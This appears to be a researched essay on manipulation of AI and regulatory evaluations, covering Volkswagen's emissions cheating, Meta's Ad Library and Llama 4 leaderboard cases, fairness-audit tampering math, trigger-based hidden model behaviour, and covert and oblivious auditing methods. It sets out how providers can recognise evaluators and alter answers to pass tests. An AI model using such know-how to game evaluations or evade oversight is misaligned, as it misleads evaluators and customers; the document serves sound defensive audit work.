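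Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. In January 2017, it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion to resolve civil claims. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* lists obstruction of justice for destroying documents among the charges. A separate settlement in 2016 had already cost the company billions. The 2017 payments come to about $7,300 per car. But if a manager in 2006 had put the chance of exposure at 2%, the expected cost of those payments would have been $146 per car, a modest price for selling a car that couldn't otherwise be sold legally.

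### Meta's Ad Library

An evaluator of an AI endpoint is more like the Japanese regulators who tested Meta, because their test ran on the company's own servers. Meta's Ad Library is a public, searchable database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The regulators searched it to see how many advertisements they could find for fraudulent investment schemes or with fake celebrity endorsements. According to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2025) carried on 31 December, Meta knew about these searches, and one internal document called them a "simple test" of how well it was tackling scams.

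Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of the full investigation, gives Meta's estimates that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to introduce and that the company could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by turning away unverified advertisers. On annual revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss would be up to about $7.9 billion. Verification in Japan alone would have cost much less, but Meta was resisting similar rules in many countries.

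Meta could see what people searched for in its ad library. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often searched for to find fraudulent advertisements. They repeated those searches and deleted any advertisement that looked fraudulent, both from the library and Meta's platforms. Internal documents described the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

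*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes the search terms as those of the regulators, but according to Reuters they were the most common terms among Japanese users of the library generally. This makes the case more worrying for evaluators, because it suggests that Meta didn't need to know which searches came from officials. Other people looking for scams used similar words, so cleaning up the results for popular searches also cleaned up the results regulators saw.

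Within a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 problematic advertisements in a week and none on its last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing. Japan didn't introduce the verification rule, but the documents don't show that the cleaner search results were the reason. Meta then built keyword lists for other countries, meant to "mimic what regulators may search for", and added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators in markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

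Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that there was nothing misleading about removing scam advertisements. He said the company had deleted them from its platforms as well as the library, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. His defence is reasonable up to a point, because Meta's users were spared the advertisements that staff deleted, whereas Volkswagen's cars still polluted as much as ever outside the laboratory.

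But the defence doesn't address the complaint about the test. Suppose that 10,000 scam advertisements are running in a country and searches for popular terms find 1,000 of them. If the company deletes those 1,000, the total falls by 10%, but a regulator who repeats the searches sees a fall of 100%. The searches stopped being a useful sample of everything on the platform when Meta gave special attention to the advertisements they would find.

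When Taiwan required advertisers to verify their identity, Meta's systems showed the blocked advertisements more often to users in other countries. Taiwan's regulators could have measured a real improvement at home without learning that part of the harm had moved abroad.

An AI provider could copy the Ad Library tactic by collecting an evaluator's harmful questions and blocking those exact questions for everyone. Doing so secretly because of the evaluation would be endpoint manipulation, even though the evaluator and customers received the same service. Comparing the evaluator's answers with an ordinary customer's would not detect it. The evaluator would need to ask new questions, perhaps the same requests reworded, to find out whether the model had become any safer.

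Meta has so far faced much milder consequences than Volkswagen did. *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms* (Lennett, 2026) describes a class action that the Consumer Federation of America filed in Washington, D.C., in April 2026. The complaint cites the Ad Library tactic among many other allegations, which are not court findings.

Japan was still asking for stronger identity checks on 7 August 2026, when several authorities made a joint request to five social media companies, according to MLex's *Japan asks Google, Meta, TikTok, others to tighten anti-fraud measures* (2026). The authorities also asked how many fraudulent advertisements the companies had removed. Japan's Digital Agency says the request is meant to strengthen the companies' voluntary initiatives. The authorities would thus still depend on the companies for the figures, and a count of removed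 advertisements doesn't show how many remain.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating like a chess player's. Under the usual formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. Meta chose which model to submit and knew that visitors' votes would determine the score, so it didn't need to detect this test.

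In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with publicly downloadable weights. Willison's *Llama 4* quotes Meta's announcement, which credited an "experimental chat version" with a rating of 1417. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many people assumed the ranking applied to the model they could download, but users soon noticed that the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

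LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, including the questions, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the leaderboard version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". LMArena added the public version to the site, and Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that it ranked below rivals that were months old.

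Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. A Meta executive also denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". But readers were not told that the score didn't apply to the public model.

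The evidence therefore shows that Meta used a special version for the test, but not that it tried to keep this secret. The partial disclosure was of little help to someone choosing a model. A developer who downloaded Maverick because it ranked second received a model that ranked considerably lower. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as it expected model providers to, and announced updated leaderboard policies to prevent further confusion. Because the public weights were available, LMArena could settle the factual question quickly by running both versions on its site.

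A company can also improve its ranking by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and argued that selective publication biased the ranking. LMArena replied that it invited all providers to submit more models, and that if one company chose to run more tests than another, the other was not being treated unfairly.

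LMArena's reply addresses fairness between companies, but the published score can still be too high. Every rating contains some random error, so the highest of many ratings is likely to have benefited from luck. If 27 variants are equally good and their ratings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of only 53%, but it can change the order of closely ranked models. Scoring the chosen version only on votes collected after its release would remove this bias.

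### Mismatches without a proven motive

Researchers who study social media often have to use data or software the platform supplies, and the company usually knows who they are because they have applied for access. Godinot and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which TikTok's research interface failed to reflect what users experienced. They also cite a 2021 press report about errors in data that Facebook had given to academics. Those errors undermined work the academics had already published.

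Like drift at an AI endpoint, such a mismatch can have an innocent cause. A research interface is usually separate from the public app, so it may omit material because of a privacy rule, fall behind after an update, or contain a bug. But the gap in the records would look the same if the company had removed embarrassing material.

During Facebook's 2020 study of political polarisation, the algorithm that researchers were studying, which selects posts for users' feeds, changed without notice, according to Godinot and colleagues. Suppose a feed algorithm normally shows 20 misleading posts per thousand and an alternative shows 15. If the company temporarily adjusts its algorithm to show only 12, researchers will find that it does better than the alternative, although it does worse for the rest of the year. A company may have good reasons to change its feed around an election, and a change that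 reaches every user may have nothing to do with the study. The finding would still be wrong for ordinary times, and researchers who didn't know about the change couldn't correct for it.

Showing that a mismatch was deliberate would require evidence that it was tied to the researchers' accounts or the dates of their study, or an internal record of the decision. Investigators had strong evidence of this kind against Volkswagen, because the curves stored in the engine software closely matched official tests and employees had discussed beating those tests in company emails. Without such evidence, an evaluator can responsibly report only that the test didn't represent ordinary use. That can be reason enough to withhold a favourable verdict, because a customer who receives a less safe system than the evaluator did faces the same risk whether the cause was fraud or a bug.

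Platforms can also obstruct research without altering anything. Godinot and colleagues mention companies that repeatedly delayed the data access they had promised, or never provided it. An evaluator who receives a model two days before its release has a similar problem. The model's answers may be genuine, but the evaluator has little time to ask difficult questions or investigate odd results.

### The record for AI safety evaluations

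None of these cases proves that an AI company altered a model just for a safety evaluation. Volkswagen deceived a safety regulator about its cars, the Ad Library case concerned advertisements, and the special version of Llama 4 competed in a popularity ranking.

Even if no such case had ever become public, that would be reassuring only to the extent that manipulation was likely to be exposed. If each manipulation has an independent 40% chance of exposure, the probability that at least one of ten becomes public is 99.4%. If the chance is 2%, all ten would stay secret about 82% of the time, and all of fifty about 36% of the time. A clean record is therefore good evidence of honesty if manipulation is likely to be detected and weak evidence otherwise, but it is never evidence of guilt.

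Detection is probably harder for a closed AI model than in the cases above. Researchers could drive a Volkswagen on an ordinary road and copy its software, anyone could download the public version of Maverick, and Reuters obtained Meta's internal documents. With a closed model, an outsider may have to rely on a leak, or buy ordinary access and compare the answers with those from the evaluated endpoint. If a safety test is run before the model's release, outsiders can't make that comparison until the product goes on sale, and by then the provider may have changed it for legitimate reasons.

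The record is also short. Volkswagen put its software in cars sold in the United States from the 2009 model year, and the EPA did not issue its notice until 2015, even though regulators could buy and test the cars at any time. AISI has existed only since 2023, so a scheme that began with its earliest tests and took as long to uncover as Volkswagen's would still be secret.

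## How little must change, and what a pass is then worth

Researchers have calculated the fewest answers a provider must change to turn a fail into a pass on a fairness test. The number is often a tiny fraction of the test's answers.

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and an evaluator wants to know whether the model treats men and women alike. The *demographic parity gap* is the approval rate for men minus the approval rate for women. The evaluator estimates this gap from an audit set of applications and passes the model if the gap, in either direction, is no larger than a chosen tolerance, ε. The calculation uses only the model's decisions, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which applicants would have repaid. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, point out that this makes the gap the easiest fairness measure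 to manipulate. The provider can approve a few more women without worrying whether those decisions are accurate.

### The minimum number of altered answers

Say the audit set contains 200 men and 200 women, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The model approves 120 of the men (60%) and 108 of the women (54%), so the gap is 6 points and the model should fail. If the provider approves two more women, their rate rises to 55% and the model passes.

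Changing one answer moves the approval rate of that person's group by one divided by the size of the group. A single change therefore has most effect in the smaller group, whose size is n_min. If the true gap in the audit set is d, the number of answers the provider must change, m, satisfies

m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min,

rounded up to a whole number. Godinot and colleagues prove this, and their own example has the same result as the bank's: with 400 balanced questions, hiding a disparity of 0.01 takes two altered answers, or 0.5% of the total. The formula gives a lower limit, but the provider can generally reach it by making all its changes in the smaller group.

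Doubling the audit set to 800 would raise the number of changes to four, which is still 0.5% of the answers. The provider needs fewer changes when one group is much smaller than the other. With 360 men and 40 women, each extra approval raises the women's rate by 2.5 points, so one altered answer would be more than enough. Hiding a large gap takes more changes. If the model's gap were 20 points in the balanced set, the provider would have to change 30 answers.

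The provider can do all of this without making its model fairer. Godinot and colleagues assume that it can override individual answers as they leave the server, which is the worst case for the evaluator. A provider that had to retrain its model instead might need to change more answers, because retraining rarely changes only the intended ones.

### What a few canaries catch

An evaluator can plant canaries in the audit set and look for altered answers among them. Let k be the number of canaries, n the size of the audit set, and q the chance that a canary looks like any other question to the provider. The probability of catching the manipulation is then

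1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

With two altered answers out of 400, q = 0.8 and five canaries, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. Fifty canaries raise it to about 18%. For an even chance, the evaluator would need to know the true answers to more than a third of the questions, and would then have little need for the test. Five canaries would therefore keep p in the honesty condition, pF ≥ G, at 2% or less.

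Godinot and colleagues also did the calculation for models trained on three real datasets, covering credit-card defaults, reoffending (the COMPAS dataset) and hate speech on Twitter. In each case the provider wants to hide half the gap.

| Task and groups compared | Size of audit set | Answers changed | Caught with 5 canaries | Caught with 50 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default, by gender | 6,750 | 38 | 2.2% | 20.2% |
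| Credit-card default, by marital status | 6,750 | 14 | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| Reoffending, by gender | 1,389 | 20 | 5.6% | 44.0% |
| Reoffending, by race | 1,389 | 39 | 10.7% | 67.9% |
| Hate speech, by language | 18,225 | 7 | 0.2% | 1.5% |

The canaries work best where the model is most unfair, because the provider then has more to hide. They work worst on the hate-speech data, where the gap is under one point and the smaller group makes up only 8% of cases. Godinot and colleagues respond by hiding the questions that count toward the result among many others that don't, which forces the provider to alter far more answers.

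The table also somewhat overstates how easily the evaluator would detect tampering. It counts every altered canary as a detection, which requires the evaluator to know what the model normally answers. If people labelled the canaries by hand, the evaluator knows only the correct answers, and models make mistakes even without tampering. The reoffending models were right about two-thirds of the time, so a wrong answer to one canary would be very little evidence of tampering. The provider may even have replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

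### Why the provider's answers can't expose it

Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem if every answer comes from the provider. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, consider a regulator who tests a platform through an interface the platform supplies. The platform knows the measure and the threshold, so it can send the answers a compliant system would give. Any rule that failed the platform on those answers would also fail an honest platform whose system does comply.

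They also show that a regulator can't avoid this problem by checking every answer against outside information. A regulator with good enough information to do that could calculate the result without the interface, while one that needs the interface has to take some of its answers on trust. Many real cases lie between these extremes, where an imperfect second source may still expose a manipulation.

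Their "blind spot" theorem concerns a platform that hides discrimination by turning some of the disadvantaged group's refusals into approvals. If the platform reverses a large enough share of them, an evaluator who sees only its answers will pass an unfair system. The formula printed with the theorem gives a negative number for that share at any threshold below 100%, but the share can be derived from the definitions. Suppose the favoured group's approval rate is a, the disadvantaged group's is b, and the rule requires b to be at least τ times a. Ignoring sampling error, the platform has to reverse (τa − b)/(1 − b) of the refusals.

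Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Women received the favourable answer 0.24 times as often as men, while the rule required a ratio of at least 0.8. The evaluator wrongly passed the system once the platform had reversed about 32% of the women's unfavourable answers. The formula gives the same figure for rates of, for example, 50% for men and 12% for women. That share is far larger than two answers in 400 because the system was so far from complying. Yet without a second source, the evaluator could not distinguish even this much manipulation from honest compliance.

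If a provider knows what an evaluator considers plausible, the evaluator cannot detect manipulation by looking for implausible answers, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove in a 2025 paper. The evaluator might, for instance, train its own model on public data and check whether the provider's answers resemble those of a competent system. At least one plausible system must also be fair, because otherwise the evaluator could condemn the provider without testing it. The provider can give the answers that this fair system would give, and so appear both fair and honest.

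Private reference data gives the evaluator some advantage, because the provider must guess which changes will look suspicious. The provider's natural strategy is to stay close to its real model and change as few answers as it can. The proof also assumes that the provider sees all the questions before answering any. Evaluators usually ask them one at a time, which makes the provider's task harder because it must choose its early answers without knowing the later questions.

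### A model that changes after the test

A provider can also change its model after the test. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider that answers truthfully during the test and may then replace the model. The evaluator could repeat its questions at any time, so the new model must give the same answers to them, but it can behave differently on every other input.

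The paper measures the danger by how much the demographic parity gap could differ between two models that agree on the whole audit set. The gap can be anything from −1 to 1, so the largest possible difference is 2. If the provider uses a type of model that can produce any pattern of answers at all, the possible difference is

2 − (s₁ + s₀),

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of the two groups that the audit set covers. Testing 10% of all the men and 10% of all the women would leave a possible difference of 1.8. With such a flexible model, one answer reveals nothing about the next, so it doesn't matter which men and women the evaluator picks. No method of choosing questions, however clever, can do better than random sampling with the right number from each group. A related result covers models that can memorise arbitrary answers to a limited number of questions and still perform well on the rest,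 as some large models do.

On three datasets, Godinot and colleagues compared 500 configurations of four kinds of classifier, from simple linear models to gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The more easily a configuration could fit arbitrary answers, the more its fairness could change after the test. Choosing the configuration that was hardest to audit lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most cases. But on the two larger datasets, the fairness of the configurations that performed best on new data could hardly change. An honest provider would probably choose one of those, so the danger comes mainly from a provider that picks a flexible model on purpose. The evaluator needs new questions to find out whether an old pass still holds.

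### From yes/no classifiers to language models

These proofs concern models that answer yes or no. The counting argument extends to any score on which one answer has a limited effect, including other fairness measures and scores on tasks with several possible answers. Godinot and colleagues leave numerical outputs to later work.

On a safety test of 500 harmful requests, scored by the share that the model fulfils, each answer moves the score by 0.2 percentage points. If the limit is 2% and the model fulfils 5%, the provider has to change 15 answers to pass. If the evaluator instead gave a separate verdict on each of 25 topics, with 20 requests per topic, each answer would move a topic's score by 5 points, and changing one could turn a fail into a pass. Tests made up of long programming or hacking tasks have the same weakness, because evaluators can rarely run many such tasks.

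For language models, some changes are much easier than others. The provider of a loan model can write "approve" as easily as "refuse". The provider of a language model can easily replace a harmful answer with a refusal, or spoil a correct answer to make the model look less capable. But it can't turn a failed programming task into a success unless it has something that can do the task, such as a stronger model or more computation. Raising a capability score may therefore require just as few changes, but each one is harder to make.

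Canaries are also harder to use because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so one surprising answer could be due to chance. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) deals with this by comparing the endpoint's answers with many answers from the tester's own copy of the advertised model. An outside evaluator has no such copy if the weights are secret.

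*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) detects model substitution by asking factual questions that a model answers consistently, including some it consistently gets wrong. In simulations, the method detected substitution 95% of the time when as few as 15% of requests went to another model. In the loan example, however, the provider altered only 0.5% of the answers. A provider that replaced a few harmful answers with refusals would also have no reason to change the factual ones, so the answers to these questions might never change.

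The single-source argument carries over most fully because it doesn't depend on the form of the answers. If the provider can produce the text that an acceptable model would have written, the evaluator receives the same evidence whether or not the provider's model is acceptable.

In the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) reaches a related conclusion without assuming yes/no answers. Srivastava considers a model whose harmful behaviour depends on a trigger that is rare in the test and common in ordinary use. If the trigger appears in one test question in 10,000, a test of 500 randomly drawn questions has a 95% chance of missing it, and the evaluator would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. Srivastava is concerned with triggers inside the model, but a provider that recognises the evaluator's account can ensure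 that the evaluator never tests the system that ordinary users get.

The results on models that change after the test are the least certain to transfer to large language models. Godinot and colleagues tested only classifiers that work on tables of data, and their formula needs a finite list of possible inputs, which nobody could write for a chatbot. Large language models can memorise a lot and still perform well on new questions, so they are probably hard to audit, but the experiments don't establish this.

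### What a pass is worth

By Bayes' rule, how much a reader should trust a pass depends on the share of models that are unsafe and on how often safe and unsafe models pass. Nobody knows these rates for real models, so suppose there are 1,000 imaginary ones, each from a different provider, and 300 are unsafe. Without manipulation, 90% of the unsafe models and 5% of the safe ones fail the test. Assume also that only providers of unsafe models manipulate the test, and that those who do always pass.

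| Share of unsafe models whose providers manipulate | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 665 | 4% |
| One in ten | 57 | 665 | 8% |
| Half | 165 | 665 | 20% |
| All | 300 | 665 | 31% |

If no provider manipulates the evaluation, a pass lowers the probability that a model is unsafe from 30% to about 4%. If the providers of just one in ten unsafe models manipulate it, the probability after a pass almost doubles. If the providers of all unsafe models do, a model that passes is slightly more likely to be unsafe than an untested one, because 35 safe models fail and no unsafe ones do.

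Making the test more accurate barely lowers the risk after a pass. If half of the unsafe models have manipulating providers, raising the honest catch rate from 90% to 99% lowers that risk from 19.9% to 18.6%. With the original test, the five canaries that catch a manipulation 2% of the time would lower it to 19.6%, and a check that caught 40% of manipulations would lower it to 13.6%. An evaluator would therefore gain more from improving its checks on the provider than from writing harder questions.

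Honest providers lose too, because customers can't tell their passes from manipulated ones. Suppose an unsafe model would cost a customer $1 million. The expected loss from buying a model that has passed is about $43,000 if nobody manipulates, and about $199,000 if half of the providers of unsafe models do. In the second case, a careful customer will offer every provider, honest or not, $156,000 less. An honest provider could therefore gain up to that amount per customer by accepting a check that a manipulator would fail.

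## Testing without being recognised

Most of the manipulations described so far depend on the provider knowing which requests come from the evaluator. A provider that can't tell must either treat the evaluator like any other customer or change its service for a much larger group of people. Evaluators can make themselves harder to recognise by opening accounts under other names, spreading out their questions, writing new ones and testing again unannounced. Even if the provider knows about a test, a cryptographic method can hide which answers will count.

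### Buying access like anyone else

The easiest step is to open an account with no visible connection to the evaluator. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and the endpoints that serve them, does this routinely. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* says the company tests through a mix of anonymous accounts and access that providers have supplied for benchmarking. Where its main account isn't anonymous, it registers a separate anonymous one, sends identical requests from both, and investigates if the results differ materially.

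An anonymous account hides the evaluator's name, but other details can reveal it. Artificial Analysis forbids providers from singling out its traffic by account, key, network address, request headers, content or pattern of use. A covert evaluator can use that list to check what to disguise. A new email address won't help much if the requests come from the same servers, in the same format and at the same hours as those from the declared account. A payment card or an office network could also identify the evaluator.

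Identical requests make the two accounts' results easier to compare, but they also let the provider link the accounts. A provider that has just received an unusual 10,000-word prompt from a known evaluator can recognise it when an anonymous account sends it an hour later. The evaluator should therefore send each request from the anonymous account first. The provider can still find the match in its logs later and flag the anonymous account, so the evaluator should also replace its anonymous accounts regularly.

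If Artificial Analysis reasonably suspects that a provider is giving it special treatment, it may measure the endpoint again from an ordinary account and publish those figures, remove the provider from its rankings, or disclose publicly what happened. Much of its policy concerns speed, which a provider can increase for an evaluator by, for example, processing fewer requests at once on the same machine. But evaluators can also use an ordinary account to measure how often a publicly sold model refuses harmful requests.

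### Scattering the questions

Five hundred similar questions in an hour stand out no matter who sends them. With 20 accounts, the evaluator could send one question per account per day and finish in 25 days. This avoids the burst of activity, but the provider may update the model in that time, and the results would then describe a mixture of versions. The evaluator could also hide each test question among nine ordinary requests, which would multiply the number of requests by ten.

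Neither approach works well for long tasks. A simulated break-in may take hundreds of requests, each depending on the last. The evaluator can't divide them among accounts without passing the whole history from one account to the next.

Providers also have a good reason to look for related activity across sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread out in this way, so the company wants to store requests long enough to correlate them. Anthropic describes this as a defence against attackers and people who steal customers' passwords, and there is no evidence that it uses the system to find evaluators. But software that can link a hacker's accounts could probably also link those of someone testing the model's hacking ability.

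### Writing questions that nobody has published

A company can't recognise new questions simply by comparing them with published tests, and its model can't have memorised the answers. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming site but none of ten recent ones. The model had probably seen the older problems in training.

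Test questions don't stay secret for long once testing begins. As Truong and colleagues point out, the provider can log the full text of every question. The log may then end up in training data. Some benchmarks reduce the problem by generating new questions from templates for each run, but the provider can still learn what the templates look like.

A provider or its model may also know the type of question without having seen the exact question. The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made the puzzles, thinks the pattern fits training on that genre, though his test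 can't identify the training data. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Two games are too few to decide between these explanations, but they illustrate why an evaluator should vary the kind of task as well as the wording.

Besides its semi-private tasks, ARC Prize has a fully private set, which it uses for its own competition, shares with only a few trusted parties and never sends to commercial endpoints. When it checks the semi-private set for leaks, it treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a warning. This works when the public tasks are easier, as in ARC-AGI-1. In ARC-AGI-3 the public tasks are harder, so semi-private scores are already higher and a leak would widen the gap.

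Logging has already prevented one test. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all users to let it keep their questions and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize then declined to run its verified tests, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the 30-day rule was still the default for Fable 5 and five related models in November 2026. Eligible customers can temporarily avoid it only for their own internal business applications, which don't obviously include a public benchmark. Claude Opus 5 isn't on the list, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives semi-private scores for it.

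Anthropic is also introducing a system in which customers keep the stored requests in their own cloud accounts. If evaluators could use it, Anthropic would no longer hold a month of their questions. But its automated monitors would still scan the requests, which would still have to reach the model in readable form.

### Coming back without warning

Repeating a test on an unannounced date takes the most effort, because the evaluator has to maintain its accounts and keep writing questions long after publishing a verdict. This hides the test's timing from the provider, which matters if the provider changes the served system only for the announced evaluation. If the provider serves the changed system for two weeks in a year, a test on a randomly chosen day has a 96% chance of falling outside that period.

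If the evaluator reuses questions, a provider with logs can recognise a repeat test immediately, even when the date doesn't reveal it. New questions avoid this but make the comparison less precise. If an unchanged model fulfils 5% of harmful requests, two tests with 500 different questions each will still give rates that differ by more than 2.7 percentage points about one time in twenty. An evaluator who sees a smaller difference therefore has little reason to suspect that the model has changed.

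Testing on a regular timetable also makes the tester easier to recognise. Artificial Analysis tests most endpoints every six hours, which is sensible for monitoring speed, and uses different prompts for each run. But it publishes the interval, so a provider could look for an account that becomes busy four times a day.

### Hiding which answers count

In the oblivious audit of Godinot and colleagues, the provider knows who the evaluator is, when the test takes place and every possible question, but not which of its answers the evaluator will use. The method relies on *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic technique for fetching an item from a database without the database's owner learning which one.

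Consider their audit of a model trained on the COMPAS dataset to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It has four steps:

1. The evaluator and the provider agree on a candidate set of 2,778 cases. Either side can propose the cases, and the other can ask for additions or deletions until the set is representative.
2. The provider runs its model on all 2,778 cases and stores the answers in a table. It sends the evaluator a digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the table. The digest doesn't reveal the answers, but it commits the provider to them, because the evaluator could detect a later change.
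3. The evaluator secretly draws 1,389 cases at random and retrieves their answers. Each request is, in essence, an encrypted row of zeros with a single one marking the position of the wanted answer. The provider multiplies this row by its table while the row is still encrypted, and only the evaluator can decrypt the result.
4. The evaluator calculates the demographic parity gap from the retrieved answers and checks the canaries for signs of tampering. It could have obtained their true answers earlier by asking the same questions from an ordinary account.

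The method also protects the provider, because the evaluator learns no more about the model than in an ordinary test of 1,389 cases. It takes little computing time. In tests of the retrieval software, fetching an answer took about a millisecond from a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold about a million yes/no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte table.

Godinot and colleagues then calculated how much harder cheating becomes on three datasets, again assuming that the provider wants to hide half the gap. The table gives their results with 50 canaries.

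| Task and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, oblivious audit | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit-card default, by education | 27 of 6,750 | 107 of 13,500 | 15% | 27% |
| Reoffending, by gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
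| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

### Why the detection rates roughly double

Godinot and colleagues conclude that a dishonest provider must falsify many more answers under their method. Their theorem is weaker than that. It gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with a chosen probability, 1 − δ:

(|d| − ε + γ) × N_min, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min).

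Here d is the gap in the whole candidate set and ε is the tolerance. N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set, and n_min is its size in the evaluator's random sample. The margin γ protects the provider if the sample happens to show a larger gap than the candidate set. But a number of changes that is enough to pass may not be the minimum.

For reoffending by race, the gap is 16.4 percentage points and the tolerance is half that, 8.2 points. For an 80% chance of passing, the provider needs a margin of 11.3 points. Subtracting the margin from the tolerance gives a negative target, which no provider can reach. In such cases Godinot and colleagues report the number of changes that would erase the gap, which here is 156. They say the target is negative in some of their configurations, but judging by their figures, it is negative in all seven.

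Every row of the table therefore compares hiding half the gap in an ordinary audit with hiding all of it in an oblivious one. The candidate set is twice the size of the audit set and has the same mix of groups, so the share of answers the provider alters doubles by construction. The chance that a canary exposes the change depends on that share, so the low detection rates almost double. If the provider had wanted to hide three-quarters of the gap, detection in the same calculation for reoffending by race would have risen only from 82% to 90%.

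A provider willing to take some risk can alter far fewer answers. If it reduces the gap in the candidate set to exactly 8.2 points, about half of random samples will show a gap within the tolerance. This takes 78 changes among 2,778 answers, the same share as 39 among 1,389, so the chance of detection by the canaries is still 68%. A few more changes quickly raise the chance of passing, because the sample's gap typically differs from the true one by no more than about 2 points. The next table uses a normal approximation for the 80% case and assumes that passing is independent of avoiding detection by the canaries.

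| Audit and provider's aim | Answers changed | Caught with 50 canaries | Passes without being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, certain to pass | 39 of 1,389 | 68% | 32% |
| Oblivious, even chance of passing | 78 of 2,778 | 68% | 16% |
| Oblivious, 80% chance of passing | 94 of 2,778 | 75% | 20% |
| Oblivious, whole gap erased | 156 of 2,778 | 90% | 10% |

In this example, the oblivious audit still lowers the provider's best chance of getting away with the manipulation from 32% to about 21%, mostly because the provider can no longer be sure of passing. But a provider has no reason to choose the clumsy strategy that produces the 90% figure.

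A larger candidate set wouldn't improve these odds much. With 27,780 cases, the provider would have to change ten times as many answers, but the same share of the total. Godinot and colleagues suggest instead asking for the smaller group's answers first. If the provider could then alter only the larger group's answers, it would need 151 changes for an even chance of passing, and the canaries would catch 89% of attempts. However, a provider that already knows its model's gap could make its changes in the smaller group from the start.

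The method has a more serious weakness with language models. The provider sees the whole candidate set, so the evaluator can't include questions that must stay secret. The provider can also give every answer special treatment, so it doesn't need to know which ones count. In the earlier example, it spent $2 on each of 500 answers. Doing the same for 5,000 candidate questions would cost $10,000, which is trivial compared with the possible gain. The provider would then have committed to answers from the wrong system, and only canaries taken from ordinary use could reveal the substitution.

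Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that providers can still manipulate the whole candidate set. They suggest that a stronger version would let the evaluator send encrypted questions that the model answers without anyone decrypting them. This kind of computation is currently slow and often requires changes to the model.

### Where an evaluator can't stay hidden

An evaluator can't pass as an ordinary user of an unreleased model, because every outside request to its endpoint comes from someone the provider has invited. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranked Claude Fable 5 first on its index, tested the model before launch in cooperation with Anthropic. The same problem remains after release if access is limited. Anthropic offers its Claude Mythos models only to approved partners, so an evaluator can't get access anonymously.

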